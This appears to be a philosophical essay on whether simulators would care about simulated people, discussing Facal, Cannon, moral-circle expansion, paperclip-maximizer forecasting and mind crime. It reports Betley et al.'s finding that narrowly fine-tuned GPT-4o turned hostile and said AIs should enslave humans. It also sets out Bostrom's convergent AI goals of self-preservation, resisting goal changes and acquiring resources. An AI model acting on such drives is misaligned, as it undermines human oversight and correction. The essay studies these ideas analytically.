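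If an AI carries out the descendants' wishes, its makers have solved their own alignment problem, but the people they simulate may gain nothing from it. Imagine a historian who asks such an AI why a certain republic collapsed. The most accurate method is to simulate the republic ten thousand times, including its slavery and sieges. If the historian's people care about simulated slaves, and the AI respects everything they care about, it will look for another method. If they have never thought about simulated slaves, the AI is indifferent to the slaves because it is perfectly loyal to its makers, and it has no reason to avoid the simulations. It may even do more harm than the historian would have done alone, because she might have stopped after watching the first siege, but with the AI she only reads the results.

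We can infer least about an AI whose makers failed to set its goals. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, an essay written partly with GPT-4, discusses the AI researcher Paul Christiano's comparisons of AIs to our children and to powerful corporations. Children start with some empathy because they have human biology and grow up among humans. Christiano preferred the comparison to corporations, which people also create but which mostly act as if indifferent to people in general. The essay adds that even the empathy that restrains humans from hurting one another would not, by default, extend to simulated beings.

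An AI could also inherit only some of its makers' values, which might be worse for simulated people than if it inherited none. If it shared its makers' fascination with people but not their concern for them, it would have a reason to run simulations but no reason to make them pleasant.

A simulator can inherit kindness from its makers only if they care about simulated people and that concern survives in whatever ends up running the simulation.

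### Facal's argument from cooperation

Facal (2024), in *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, argues that the makers probably would care. He begins with the old question of why an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God would allow suffering, and puts it to simulators. Since they would have nearly unlimited power over their simulation and know nearly everything that happened in it, they must be lacking in goodness if they allow disasters like the Lisbon earthquake of 1755, which killed around 12,000 people by Facal's figure. Facal thinks this unlikely, for the following reasons:

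1. Only collaborative and cooperative civilisations can make such simulations.
2. Civilisations of this kind will be benevolent, and will most likely have expanded their moral circle (the set of beings whose interests they take into account) far enough to include simulated people who are conscious.
3. Benevolent simulators would most likely not inflict widespread suffering on the people they simulate.

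Since our world does contain widespread suffering, he concludes that we probably don't live in a simulation.

Facal assumes the first premise and argues mainly for the second. He argues that malevolent beings couldn't cooperate for long, so any cooperative species must have evolved some altruism. In humans, according to the psychologist Joshua Greene, this includes an aversion to harming one another, a concern for reputation and a readiness to punish cheats. Facal expects such benevolence to spread as cooperation does, first to more distant partners and eventually to beings who don't cooperate at all. He borrows a possible mechanism from the psychologist Michael Tomasello. When a growing group splits into smaller ones within the same tribe, its members keep treating each other well, even across the new groups.

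Facal then offers human history as a "proof of concept". The idea of a moral circle goes back at least to the Stoic philosopher Hierocles, who in the second century pictured our duties as rings around the self, with family near the centre and humanity at the edge. The 19th-century historian W. E. H. Lecky described the circle as growing from the family to the class, the nation, all humanity and finally animals. To check whether it has grown, Facal looks at violence, rights and political power, reasoning that people who accept a group as moral subjects will attack it less and share more power with it. His charts, many of them based on work by Steven Pinker and Michael Huemer, show a long decline in homicide and in the share of deaths caused by war. They also show more and more countries abolishing torture and slavery, adopting democracy and giving women the vote. Animals have gained some legal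 rights, and people now seriously discuss rights for AI. Facal accepts that there are setbacks, and claims only that the broad trend is real and that a civilisation far older than ours would have had longer to follow it.

He also considers several ways in which a simulated world might still contain suffering:

- The simulators might set the initial conditions and then leave the world alone. Facal replies that moral simulators would build in an automatic stop in case suffering became unbearable, though he admits that our world might not have reached the threshold.
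- A single malevolent person might have created our world, even if the rest of the civilisation is kind. Facal replies that simulating a whole universe would probably be a large project, beyond the resources of anyone acting alone.
- Our suffering might serve some greater good in the simulators' world. Facal has no definitive answer to this.

His general reply to all of them is that each adds a detail to the simulation hypothesis and so makes it less probable.

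The reply about the lone simulator is weak. Simulated people outnumber unsimulated ones only if simulations take few enough resources to run in great numbers, and a civilisation that can run a million of them may well have individuals who can run one. Facal himself allows, as Bostrom does, that simulators could fill in details only when somebody looks, which would reduce the resources needed. A malevolent person with a superintelligent AI also wouldn't have to persuade anyone to help.

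The general reply rests on the assumption that simulators would be kind unless something special made them otherwise. But benevolence is also a detail added to the simulation hypothesis, and whether it is more probable than the alternatives depends on the second premise. Facal also makes the alternative sound rarer than it is by calling it cruelty. A simulator could allow an earthquake without wanting anyone to suffer, just as a farmer can drain a marsh without hating frogs.

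Even if the argument works, it offers little comfort to simulated people who suffer as we do, because their simulators are among those who allow it. Suppose that, before considering suffering, we were 20% confident that we live in a simulation, and that nine in ten simulated populations have simulators who would prevent suffering like ours. If unsimulated worlds always contain such suffering, our confidence should fall to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.8), or about 2.4%. Facal thinks the reduction is significant but doesn't put a number on it.

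### Cannon's New God Argument

Lincoln Cannon, an American technologist and Mormon, draws a religious conclusion from a similar idea. He is not the Cannon who wrote with Müller about intelligence. He and Joseph West first formulated the New God Argument in 2008, and he has revised it many times since. The latest version, *New God Argument Version 4.0* (Cannon, 2026), has two halves.

The first half of Cannon's argument concerns compassion. He assumes that our civilisation probably won't go extinct before it becomes "superhuman". He holds that we will then either centralise power in what he calls a singleton or find that superhuman civilisations are more compassionate than we are. He also assumes that power will probably be decentralised, so he concludes that superhuman civilisations are probably more compassionate. The second half is a version of Bostrom's simulation argument. If our descendants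 will probably create many worlds that repeat their own evolutionary history, a superhuman civilisation probably created ours. Such a creator would probably be compassionate, which Cannon thinks may qualify it as God. He argues that people who trust in humanity's superhuman future should, to be consistent, also trust in such a creator, but he doesn't claim to have proved that God exists.

Cannon argues that a civilisation with decentralised power would need a degree of cooperation that we could hardly tell from compassion. Earlier versions of the argument were about weapons, and held that as more people gain the ability to destroy everything, a civilisation must become kinder or eventually destroy itself. Cannon traces the makers' kindness to the need to survive their own technology, while Facal traces it to the cooperation needed to build a simulation.

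Facal and Cannon draw different conclusions from suffering. Facal is confident that simulators would be kind and that our world is full of pointless suffering, so he rejects the idea that we are simulated. Cannon still believes in a compassionate creator. He writes in *Becoming God can be cruel and irrational* (2012) that the strength of his argument leads him to second-guess his own reasoning from evil, and in *Would It Be Moral to Create a World like Ours?* (2012) he looks for a purpose that could justify the risk of evil. If simulators are not generally kind, suffering does not conflict with our being simulated, and neither conclusion follows.

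Wójtowicz (2025), in *Lincoln Cannon's Transhumanist Argument for Faith in God*, examined the logic of an earlier version of the argument and found it valid only if "probably" means a probability above 50%. This condition isn't trivial, since people in a survey he cites took the word to mean anything from 45% to 85%. Even when it is met, the conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Suppose there is a 60% chance that superhuman civilisations are compassionate and a 60% chance that one of them created our world. Each statement is "probably" true, but the chance that both are true is 36% if they are independent, and could be as low as 20% if they are not.

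Wójtowicz also finds the step from destructive power to compassion "hardly convincing", and he asks towards whom superhumans would feel it. They might feel it towards one another, animals or artificial intelligence, and Cannon's premises don't specify which. An experimental version of the argument, 3.0, included the assumption that posthumans would "connect experientially" with their creations, and so would be compassionate towards us in particular. A simulator that felt our pain would have a strong reason to relieve it. The current version relies only on how superhumans share power, and they don't have to share any with the people they simulate.

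### Whether concern for partners reaches the powerless

Most of the dispositions on Greene's list reward people for being good to those who can return a favour, spread the word about a betrayal or take revenge, and simulated people can do none of these things to a simulator. Facal's argument therefore depends on the habit of kindness extending from partners to people who are of no use as partners. This does happen, for example when people send money to strangers abroad, but the need for cooperation doesn't explain why.

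Cooperation may even have evolved together with hostility to outsiders. *The coevolution of parochial altruism and war* uses game theory to explain why humans both make sacrifices for their own group and dislike other groups, when either trait alone would seem to leave a person worse off. The traits could have evolved together if hostility led to conflicts between groups and groups with both traits tended to win. A species with that history might be very good at large projects and still treat everyone outside them badly.

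In *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell (2016) defend the view that people develop an exclusive morality in response to signs of threat from outsiders. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, they call inclusive morality a "luxury good" because it is likely to be widespread and stable only in very favourable conditions, and they argue that it can erode if harsh conditions return. This is better news for simulated people than the argument from cooperation, because a civilisation that can run whole worlds is presumably rich, and it has nothing to fear from anyone inside them. But a rich civilisation can still feel threatened by its neighbours, and then it may put every spare computer into defence or research, whatever that does to the people simulated on them. Even the absence of any threat would only remove a reason for hostility, without giving the civilisation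 a reason to care about the people it simulates.

Farmed animals are the closest thing we have to a test case. They can't bargain with us, they don't threaten us, and we control nearly everything about their lives. People industrialised farming during the same period that Facal's charts show rights spreading. Humans, including those in some of the richest and most cooperative societies in history, now kill tens of billions of land animals a year, many after a life in close confinement.

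Fox made a similar point in his 2010 talk about the treatment of horses, and Cannon answered that the growing influence of the animal rights movement suggests a broader trend. Cannon may be right about where the trend leads, but concern for animals has lagged far behind the power to harm them, and anyone simulated during such a delay would suffer as the animals have. A better objection to the comparison with animals is that simulated people can talk. People in an ancestor simulation would also resemble the makers' ancestors, which ought to win them more sympathy than animals get.

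The trend is less clear than Facal's charts suggest. *The Narrowing Circle* argues that believers in an expanding moral circle count the groups that have entered it and overlook those that have left. The ancient Greeks treated the wishes of the gods as matters of state, and medieval courts tried rats and insects, sometimes acquitting them. We don't consider the loss of the gods a moral decline because we don't think they existed to be wronged. The essay also suggests that some apparent progress is a result of safety. The United States has not executed anyone for treason in decades, but no recent traitor has been in a position to get it invaded.

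As the example of the gods shows, a civilisation could leave simulated people out of its moral circle and still think well of itself if it believed they weren't conscious. Many thoughtful people in our world believe that computer programs aren't conscious. If we are simulated, they are wrong, because they are conscious programs themselves.

Facal's evidence also comes from a single species, and much of it from the last 300 years. He thinks the trend would hold for any cooperative civilisation, because the evolutionary pressures would be the same. His charts list many countries, but countries copy and pressure one another, so a hundred abolitions of slavery are much weaker evidence than a hundred independent cases would be. Other species might also cooperate for other reasons. Ants, for example, build large, orderly societies based on kinship and show no sign of concern for strangers. We don't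 know whether anything like an ant could develop computers, but if it could, we could infer very little from its long history of cooperation about how it would treat outsiders.

### When the makers lose control

Even if Facal is right that every species able to build simulations comes to care about the people in them, a simulator could still be indifferent, because its makers may have handed power to an AI that doesn't share their values. Facal considers only simulators that are civilisations or people. An AI needn't have evolved among partners, and it could benefit from a million years of its makers' cooperation without acquiring the feelings that made that cooperation possible. If the orthogonality thesis is true, its intelligence wouldn't be enough to make it care.

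Cannon's argument allows for this case, since an AI that took control of everything would be a singleton, but he excludes it by assuming that power will be spread out. He gave a reason for optimism in 2010, when he doubted that a superintelligence could last if it was too inflexible to respond to the pressures that have made humans more benevolent. But those pressures come largely from living among others of roughly equal strength, and a singleton has no equals. Cannon did agree with Fox that people should engineer benevolence into such a machine rather than wait for it to appear.

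Our own attempts to give AI systems our values have had mixed results. Developers train language models to be helpful and harmless, and in ordinary conversation the models mostly are. But in *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) showed that further training on one narrow task can change a model's behaviour well beyond that task. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on thousands of examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions that had nothing to do with code, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to those questions. When the training examples explained that the flawed code was for a class on computer security, the effect disappeared. This is evidence about early human methods, applied to systems that are not superintelligent. Other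 makers might have had a thousand years to improve their methods, or might build minds that avoid the problem, so the result shows very little about how often they would fail to pass on their values.

A superintelligence inherits concern for simulated people only if its makers come to care about them and pass that concern on. If eight in ten maker species come to care, but only half of those pass the concern on, four in ten end with a caring superintelligence. The share of ancestor simulations that have a caring simulator could be lower still. A faithful copy of a civilisation's past includes its plagues and massacres, which gives successors who care about simulated people a reason not to make one that other successors lack.

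## Why a superintelligence indifferent to people might still simulate them

An indifferent superintelligence has no moral objection to recreating a civilisation's plagues and massacres, but it still needs a reason to do so. A paperclip maximizer, for example, doesn't care about people, and every computer it builds uses metal that could have become paperclips. It will simulate people only if it expects to end up with more paperclips that way.

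If simulated people are worth anything to a superintelligence indifferent to them, it is probably as a source of information. They would not be useful as a source of electricity, which is why machines keep humans in the film *The Matrix*. Godfrey-Smith (2023) points out that the film's scheme makes no sense, because the humans have to eat. The machines would be turning chemical energy into electricity, when the hard part, as the renewable power industry has learned, is turning electricity into a fuel that stores well. Simulated people would be an even worse power supply, since they use electricity and generate none.

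### The goals that almost any agent would pursue

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals. Someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants the world's largest yacht both have a use for money. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) applies this idea to AI, arguing that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, behave like rational economic agents, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" because they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge. Most people feel no drive to file their tax returns but do so to avoid trouble.

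Bostrom's own list has five goals:

- Self-preservation, because an agent can usually do more for a future goal if it is still around.
- Goal-content integrity, which means keeping its final goals as they are.
- Cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning and more information lead to better decisions.
- Technological perfection, meaning more efficient ways to turn what it has into what it wants.
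- Resource acquisition, because matter and energy are useful for almost any project.

Bostrom argues that a superintelligence with modest goals would often keep acquiring resources even after it had enough to meet those goals. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use other galaxies to build defences, and to build computers that work out better plans for the planet. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had 32. Each check would be worth less than the last, but an agent with nothing better to do would still have reason to make it. Expansion also takes little effort once an agent can build a self-reproducing probe, since one successfully launched probe and its copies could eventually settle a large part of the observable universe.

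### From paperclips to simulated people

Bostrom mentions simulated civilisations only as one of many things a superintelligence could do with extra computing power. Getting from his five goals to simulating a world like ours takes a longer argument.

A paperclip maximizer sends out probes in every direction, and its territory grows into a huge sphere. If other civilisations have built superintelligences too, it may eventually meet a neighbour that has also been expanding. The neighbour might attack or offer to trade. How many resources the maximizer should put into defence before they meet depends on what its neighbours are like.

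Information is useful to such an agent only if it could change a decision, and here it could. Suppose the maximizer has 100 galaxies. Strong defences would use up 10 and keep the other 90 safe from anyone. Light defences would use up only 1, but a hostile neighbour would then take 50. The maximizer thinks there is a 20% chance that its neighbour is hostile. Light defences would leave it with 89 galaxies on average, so it builds strong ones and keeps 90. If it knew whether its neighbour was hostile, it would build strong defences only when it needed them, and would keep 97.2 on average. It should therefore be willing to use up to 7.2 galaxies to find out.

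The maximizer has to predict what sort of superintelligence will come from a distant galaxy, because the light it sees left that galaxy long ago, perhaps before anybody there had built a computer. It might start with whoever is going to build the superintelligence. Superintelligences could have almost any goal, but the species that first build them have all evolved, which limits what those species are like. The maximizer could simulate evolved species up to the point where they build a superintelligence, and see what kind they build.

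The maximizer would learn little from a single run, because the result might depend on an election or on which company did well that year. It needs many runs, with different species and different chance events. The people in them may suspect that they live in a simulation, as people in an unsimulated world might, but they mustn't find proof if that would change what they build. If the maximizer has to reproduce their brains in detail to predict their decisions, they may well be conscious, in which case it would have created billions of such people without caring about any of them.

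### Miller and Turchin's hypothesis

Miller and Turchin (2025), in *Our Reality*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argue that we probably live in a simulation of this kind. They take up a question that Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, had explored earlier, namely which type of simulation we most probably live in, if we live in one. They use "paperclip maximizer" loosely, and think the simulator's real goal is almost certainly something other than paperclips. Their argument has four premises:

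1. Humans are likely to create a paperclip maximizer.
2. Humans are not too unusual as a technological species, so other species often create one too.
3. Instrumental convergence will lead paperclip maximizers to spend significant resources on working out what other superintelligences they will meet.
4. We are most likely to be in whichever kind of simulation contains the most conscious observers like us.

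A paperclip maximizer could control thousands of galaxies. If it used even a small part of them for forecasting, its simulations might contain more people than everyone else's, as the fourth premise requires.

Miller and Turchin support the hypothesis with many observations, several about timing. If AI is about to transform the universe, it is strange that we live just before it does, but this would be less strange if simulators mostly ran the period leading up to a superintelligence. The hypothesis might also explain why we live so early in the universe's history. A superintelligence that started early will hold more territory, so a forecaster has more reason to study the civilisations that could produce one. And it might explain why we have met no aliens, because a species that aliens kept in check would be less useful for learning what rivals to expect.

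Other observations on the list count against a simulation made for entertainment. History has no satisfying plot and includes uncensored genocides and pandemics. Most of us also have dull roles, whereas people who play historical video games would rather be kings than peasants. Miller and Turchin think an indifferent simulator also fits the suffering in our world better.

They also offer an explanation for our recklessness. Far more kinds of superintelligence are misaligned with their makers than aligned, so a maximizer needs to run more simulations of reckless species to get a proper sample. Careful species would therefore be less common in simulations than in reality. This fits badly with the second premise. If simulators favour reckless species and we live in a simulation, we are probably more reckless than most real species, and we can't infer from our own conduct that real species often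 build paperclip maximizers. Anyone who accepts the argument's conclusion therefore has to give up some of the evidence for it, though the argument might survive, because it needs only enough maximizers to run most of the simulations.

Several of the other observations are weaker evidence than they seem, because an observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Miller and Turchin find it notable that they and their readers are so interested in the singularity, the period of extremely rapid change expected when AI overtakes humans. But people read LessWrong partly because they are interested in the singularity, and they would be interested in it whether or not anyone was simulating them. Miller and Turchin also count both the complexity of our world and the simplicity of its physical laws as evidence for their hypothesis, though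 they admit that the simplicity weakens the argument from complexity.

Their best evidence is timing, but how surprising it is that we live now depends on whom we count. About 8 billion people are alive today, and by Bostrom's rough figure 100 billion have ever lived, so about one in twelve of them is alive now. Our position looks like a coincidence only if we also count the trillions of people who may live later. Bostrom calls the assumption that we should count them much stronger and more controversial than his own indifference principle, which applies only to people who can't tell which group they belong to.

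Miller and Turchin also make predictions, which they describe as falsifiable. The simulation should end or restart once humans lose control to a superintelligence, or once they do something that ensures they will never build one. It should also have glitches, because tolerating them saves computing power, but not where they could affect AI development. Someone at OpenAI should therefore be less likely to notice one than someone at the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity. Nobody inside the simulation could observe the first prediction coming true, but if we lost control of a superintelligence and life went on, that would be good evidence against the hypothesis. *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation* is a later open letter from Miller and Turchin to the simulator.

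They list eight ways in which they could be wrong. We might not live in a simulation, and we might never create a paperclip maximizer. Huge numbers of people like us might live in simulations run for other reasons. The universe might be infinite and contain infinitely many of us both inside and outside simulations, in which case we couldn't say which is more probable. Intelligent life might be so rare, and space expanding so fast, that a maximizer would expect never to meet a rival. The other three concern the forecast itself: superintelligences might be able to predict one another without studying their makers, a maximizer might do better to estimate the range of rivals directly, and an efficient simulation might contain nobody conscious.

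### Whether only an indifferent superintelligence would want the forecast

One commenter on *Our Reality* questioned why the simulator had to be a paperclip maximizer, since any superintelligence that plans to expand, even one aligned with its makers, would like to know whom it will meet. Other commenters suggested different purposes, such as helping a civilisation that is stuck on philosophy see how others approach it. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, adds that civilisations with no connection to Earth might run simulations to study how life begins on various planets, and that we could be in one of them.

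The commenter's objection seems right. If we learned that our world was a forecast of this kind, we still wouldn't know whether its simulator was a paperclip maximizer or a superintelligence loyally serving a flourishing species, which might be just as indifferent to us.

A simulator that cares about the people it simulates would treat their suffering as a reason to look for another way to make the forecast. Suppose that equal numbers of caring and indifferent superintelligences want the forecast. All of the indifferent ones simulate conscious people, but nine in ten of the caring ones find a way to avoid doing so. If each simulation contains the same number of people, ten out of eleven people in forecasting simulations have an indifferent simulator. Another commenter thought that even an aligned superintelligence might run the simulation, because it could fake most of the suffering. That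 would lower the proportion of simulated people whose simulator is indifferent.

### What it would cost

A commenter under the post concedes that Miller and Turchin assume each simulation takes very few resources. The commenter compares running one to sending a bomber to photograph enemy territory in wartime, which is worth doing because a flight uses so few resources compared with the war.

Bostrom had worked out a rough cost in 2003. He assumed that simulating brains makes up nearly all of it, since a simulator can fill in the rest of the world as people look at it. He used estimates of a brain's computing power that range from 10^14 operations a second, based on a well-understood function of the retina, to 10^17, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire. For the mental history of humankind, he multiplied:

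100 billion people × 50 years × 30 million seconds a year × 10^14 to 10^17 operations a second

He gave the result as roughly 10^33 to 10^36 operations, but the multiplication gives 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37, fifteen times as many.

Bostrom compared this with a computer about as massive as a large planet, which by one estimate could perform 10^42 operations a second. He concluded that it could simulate humanity's whole mental history using less than a millionth of its power for one second. With the corrected figures, the version needing the most computation would take 15 millionths, so the computer could still run about 67,000 such histories every second. The correction doesn't affect his argument, because he allowed for errors of several orders of magnitude.

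A forecaster might not need many simulations. If a tenth of all species produce a certain kind of superintelligence, a random sample of 10,000 runs will typically estimate that share to within about 0.3 percentage points. But the maximizer would need a hundred million runs to see about a hundred examples of a kind that appears once in a million runs. Those runs would take the planet-sized computer about 25 minutes.

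It could also use less computing power. Tomasik expects most simulations to be short, because a simulator can run many short ones with the computing power that one long one requires. If only the last 50 years before a superintelligence matter, and 8 billion people live through them, simulating those years takes about 8% of the computing power that a complete history would. One of the post's commenters suggested simulating only the key decision-makers in full. If there were 10,000 of them, that fraction would fall to a ten-millionth. Another proposed importance sampling, which means running more simulations from moments when a small accident could change the outcome and fewer from moments when the outcome is nearly settled. Someone testing a poker program can save time in the same way by not replaying hands that the program always folds.

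But these savings also reduce the number of people in such simulations. If a maximizer runs a fixed number of simulations and can include 10,000 conscious people in each instead of 100 billion, it creates one ten-millionth as many people. This weakens Miller and Turchin's case, because their fourth premise depends on how many conscious people a kind of simulation contains. We become less likely to be among the people a maximizer simulates as it gets better at saving computing power.

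All of these figures are based on the assumption that the simulator's universe works like ours. In *On whether we're living in a simulation*, Aaronson considers the possibility that our physics is uncomputable, meaning that no ordinary computer could reproduce it. He notes that we might still live in a simulation, because the larger universe containing it might have uncomputable physics too. We don't know what resources computing would take in such a universe. Bostrom's estimate shows only that ancestor simulations would take little of a superintelligence's computing power in a universe like the one we see.

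### Whether the forecast requires conscious people

Another commenter pointed out that engineers don't track an aeroplane's molecules when they model it, because large-scale regularities let them use far less detail. Demographers can likewise estimate next year's births without knowing who will have a baby. A superintelligence might be able to use a model with no individual people in it to predict what kinds of AI evolved species build.

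Instrumental convergence might make much of the forecast unnecessary. If nearly all superintelligences seek resources and security, a maximizer doesn't have to simulate anyone to learn that its neighbours will want its galaxies. But it would still need to know their final goals in order to trade well, because a neighbour that wants galaxies as raw material will accept different bargains from one that wants to preserve them. Miller and Turchin suggest that superintelligences able to infer each other's values could begin trading before they met. The forecast is therefore most useful if superintelligences behave alike in many ways but have different final goals, as we would expect from the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence together.

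Miller and Turchin argue that simulating an actual superintelligence at the end of each run would be dangerous, because it might find a way to affect the real universe. Simulating only its makers and inferring how it would behave would be safer and take less computing power. But a maximizer that can do this is already very good at predicting minds without running them, and human minds ought to be easier to predict than a superintelligence, so it might not need to simulate people either. Perhaps a society of billions, full of accidents, is harder to predict than one mind with a clear goal. The hypothesis depends on something like this being true, and Miller and Turchin don't show that it is.

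Even a maximizer that had to model people one by one might not need the models to be conscious. It only needs to know what people will decide, so Bostrom's unconscious "shadow-people" might be enough. He wasn't sure that anything could behave indistinguishably from a human without being conscious, or how much computation shadow-people would save. But forecasting doesn't require a perfect imitation. A model that predicted 99% of an engineer's decisions might be good enough, and it is much easier to believe that such a model could feel nothing.

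An indifferent simulator would use whichever adequate model of the engineer needs the fewest resources, whether or not that model feels pain. A human research team might keep using conscious models out of habit, but we expect nearly every superintelligence to find a model that isn't conscious and needs fewer resources, if there is one. Forecasting would then create hardly any simulated people, and most people in simulations would be there for some other purpose.

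We know that we are conscious, and this may be evidence about our own simulator, if we have one. If forecasters can do without conscious people, our consciousness favours a simulator who wants conscious people for their own sake, such as a benefactor or a sadist, over a forecaster. If forecasters need conscious models, our consciousness doesn't favour either kind.

### Better uses for the computing power

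The researcher Katja Grace objects more generally to the idea that advanced civilisations would run many such simulations. She asks why simulating people who don't know where they are would be the best use of computing power. A simulation may need very little of it, but a civilisation with finite resources could do astronomically many things that need as little, and will do only a few of them. A mind that is mistaken about its situation takes about as much computing to run as one that is in touch with the real world, so she sees no reason to devote far more computing to the mistaken ones. She guesses that, among minds that believe they are at a given place in the universe, those that are right outnumber those that are wrong by at least a thousand to one on average.

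Whether we are likely to be simulated depends on the narrower comparison between simulated people who think they live before superintelligence and people who really do. Suppose a civilisation has 100 billion people before it builds a superintelligence and runs 10^20 minds afterwards. If only one in a million of those minds wrongly believes it lives in the earlier period, there are 10^14 such minds, or a thousand for every person who really lived then. The civilisation could use nearly all its computing for other things, and almost everyone with experiences like ours would still be in a simulation.

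Grace's objection still has force, because nothing guarantees even one in a million. A paperclip maximizer will run another simulation only if it expects more paperclips from it than from using the same computing power on, say, designing better factories. The first few thousand simulations might pass this test, but each one after that adds less to the forecast, and at some point the maximizer will stop. It could stop quite early and still have created vast numbers of people, since one planet-sized computer could simulate a hundred million complete histories in less than half an hour. The computing time alone is therefore unlikely to deter a maximizer that has no better way to make the forecast. If it does have a better way, Grace is probably right that it won't run simulations at all.

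### Doubts about instrumental convergence itself

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to ask what rational agents would tend to choose if their desires were selected at random. He found that rationality biases such agents towards certain choices. For example, they favour leaving less to chance, and they tend to preserve their desires, as Bostrom had conjectured. These biases lend some support to instrumental convergence, but an agent could have both without wanting to settle the galaxies or study its neighbours.

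However, agents that expand matter more to the question of who simulates people than agents with random desires do. A superintelligence that wanted only to tend one garden might never expand, despite Bostrom's argument about defences, and would then have no galaxies to use for forecasts. One that wants as many paperclips as possible has a use for every galaxy it can reach. If only one superintelligence in a hundred is like this, it could still end up with most of the territory and computers.

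Two of Bostrom's qualifications are stronger objections to Miller and Turchin's third premise. He warns that the possibility of powerful rivals complicates convergent reasons in ways we don't fully understand, and a maximizer has reason to make this forecast only if it might have rivals. He also says that we can use convergence to predict an agent's instrumental goals but not its actions, because a superintelligence may think of methods that wouldn't occur to us. We can be fairly confident that a paperclip maximizer would want to know about its rivals, but the claim that it would find out by simulating billions of conscious people is a guess that instrumental convergence doesn't support.

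If the guess is correct, the maximizer has a reason to create people and make their world realistic, but none of Bostrom's five goals gives it a reason to want their lives to go well. He describes a superintelligence that wants only to calculate the digits of pi, and imagines that the best way to get more digits is to promote human welfare. It would promote human welfare only as long as that remained true. If happier people tended to build different machines, a forecaster might also take great care over how happy its inhabitants were, but it would be trying to simulate their happiness accurately rather than to increase it.

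## How the purpose of a simulation affects the lives inside it

A simulator who wants to make forecasts wants the people in the simulation to be exactly as happy as unsimulated people would be, but simulators with other purposes would want other things. Turchin and colleagues listed purposes for which an advanced civilisation might run detailed simulations and guessed how many runs some of them would need. Confining a new AI to a virtual world until its makers trust it might take from ten to thousands of runs. Making every possible hostile AI doubt whether its world is real might take trillions. Reviving the dead might take only one run, if the simulator did it correctly.

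Our chance of being in a given type of simulation has been assumed to be proportional to its number of runs, but for welfare the number of people matters more. Chalmers's *The Simulation Hypothesis* compares one simulation of a billion conscious people with a million simulations that contain one conscious person each. The large simulation holds a thousand times as many people as the small ones combined. A purpose that requires whole populations can therefore affect far more lives than its number of runs suggests.

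If the inhabitants are conscious and the simulator wants nothing else from them, five purposes would probably compare as follows:

| Purpose | Does pain stay in? | Does the simulator deceive the inhabitants? | Does it intervene? | When does the run end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Yes, wherever it affects the outcome | Yes | Rarely, mostly to hide flaws | When the simulator has its result |
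| Historical research | Yes, as in the period under study | Yes | At the start, to change a condition, then rarely | When the period is over or the run stops being relevant |
| Entertainment | As much as the audience likes | Usually | Often | When the audience loses interest |
| Training or testing minds | If the lesson or test requires it | In a test, yes; in training, perhaps not | Often | When the mind has passed or failed |
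| Reviving the dead | Probably, where it shaped the person | Until death | Hardly at all before death | When everyone has died and moved on |

### Why an accurate simulation keeps the suffering in

Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, describes how a simulator might investigate the outbreak of the First World War by running a very large number of simulations with different starting conditions and looking for trends. Greene calls these counterfactual historical simulations.

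Suppose such a simulator feels sorry for the children who die of measles and diphtheria, and removes both diseases from the Europe of 1850. Millions more children grow up, and some of them become voters, generals and assassins. War then breaks out in, say, 25% of the runs, compared with 40% if the diseases had been left in. With 10,000 runs, chance typically shifts the estimate by only about half a percentage point. More runs would reduce that error but not the 15-point one, because removing the diseases affects every run.

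Suffering changes the outcome of a simulation because people act on it. People emigrate because they are hungry and build weapons because they fear an enemy. A simulator that wants to predict real events therefore has a reason to include suffering, even if it would prefer the people it simulates to be happy.

The simulator can still remove pain that doesn't affect later events. If a man is dying alone, it can end his experience an hour early without changing the war. Turchin and colleagues suggest that a benevolent AI could go much further by switching off people's consciousness whenever their pain passed a certain threshold. A woman in a difficult labour would still scream and later remember the pain, but she would not have felt it.

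This works only if something can behave like a woman in agony without being conscious. Chalmers believes the laws of nature rule this out for a stand-in that functions exactly as she does, though he isn't certain. He finds it harder to rule out for one that only behaves the same way. The method also deals only with the worst moments, because a simulator can't remove twenty years of poverty or loneliness without removing much of the person's life.

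How much suffering a simulator removes depends on how much it cares about the inhabitants compared with the result. In the earlier example, knowing whether its neighbour was hostile was worth up to 7.2 galaxies to a paperclip maximizer. Suppose the maximizer also cares enough about the people it simulates to give up a thousand stars to spare them a world war, which would be extremely generous by human standards. If leaving out the war made the forecast just 1% less valuable, the maximizer would lose 0.072 galaxies, or about 7 billion stars if a galaxy has 100 billion, so it would keep the war.

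An indifferent simulator can also give people good lives by accident. Research into why the First World War broke out requires some runs in which it doesn't, and in those runs men who would have died at Verdun live to have grandchildren. A forecaster that wants to know whether prosperous species build safer machines will simulate prosperous species. But the same studies may need runs in which the war lasts for twenty years or the species is starving. Unless it needs an unusual sample, an indifferent simulator will give the people it simulates roughly the range of lives that unsimulated people have.

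### Mind crime

Bostrom coined the term "mind crime" for harm that an AI does to conscious minds inside its own computations. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, gives the example of an AI that predicts human behaviour by simulating people in so much detail that they are conscious. They suffer through whatever situations the AI tests, and then it discards them. The AI can do this without affecting anything outside its own computer.

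A man who has to tell a friend that her father has died may rehearse the conversation several times in his head. This harms no one, because the friend he imagines feels nothing. If a superintelligence rehearsed the same conversation by simulating the friend in enough detail, the simulated friend would feel grief each time.

An AI could do this harm without intending it, as the forecasting paperclip maximizer would, although the word "crime" suggests intent. Arbital's *Mindcrime* adds that an AI might simulate whole civilisations, such as aliens that could be simulating it, or build parts of its own mind that are people. In the latter case, the victims wouldn't have a simulated world to live in.

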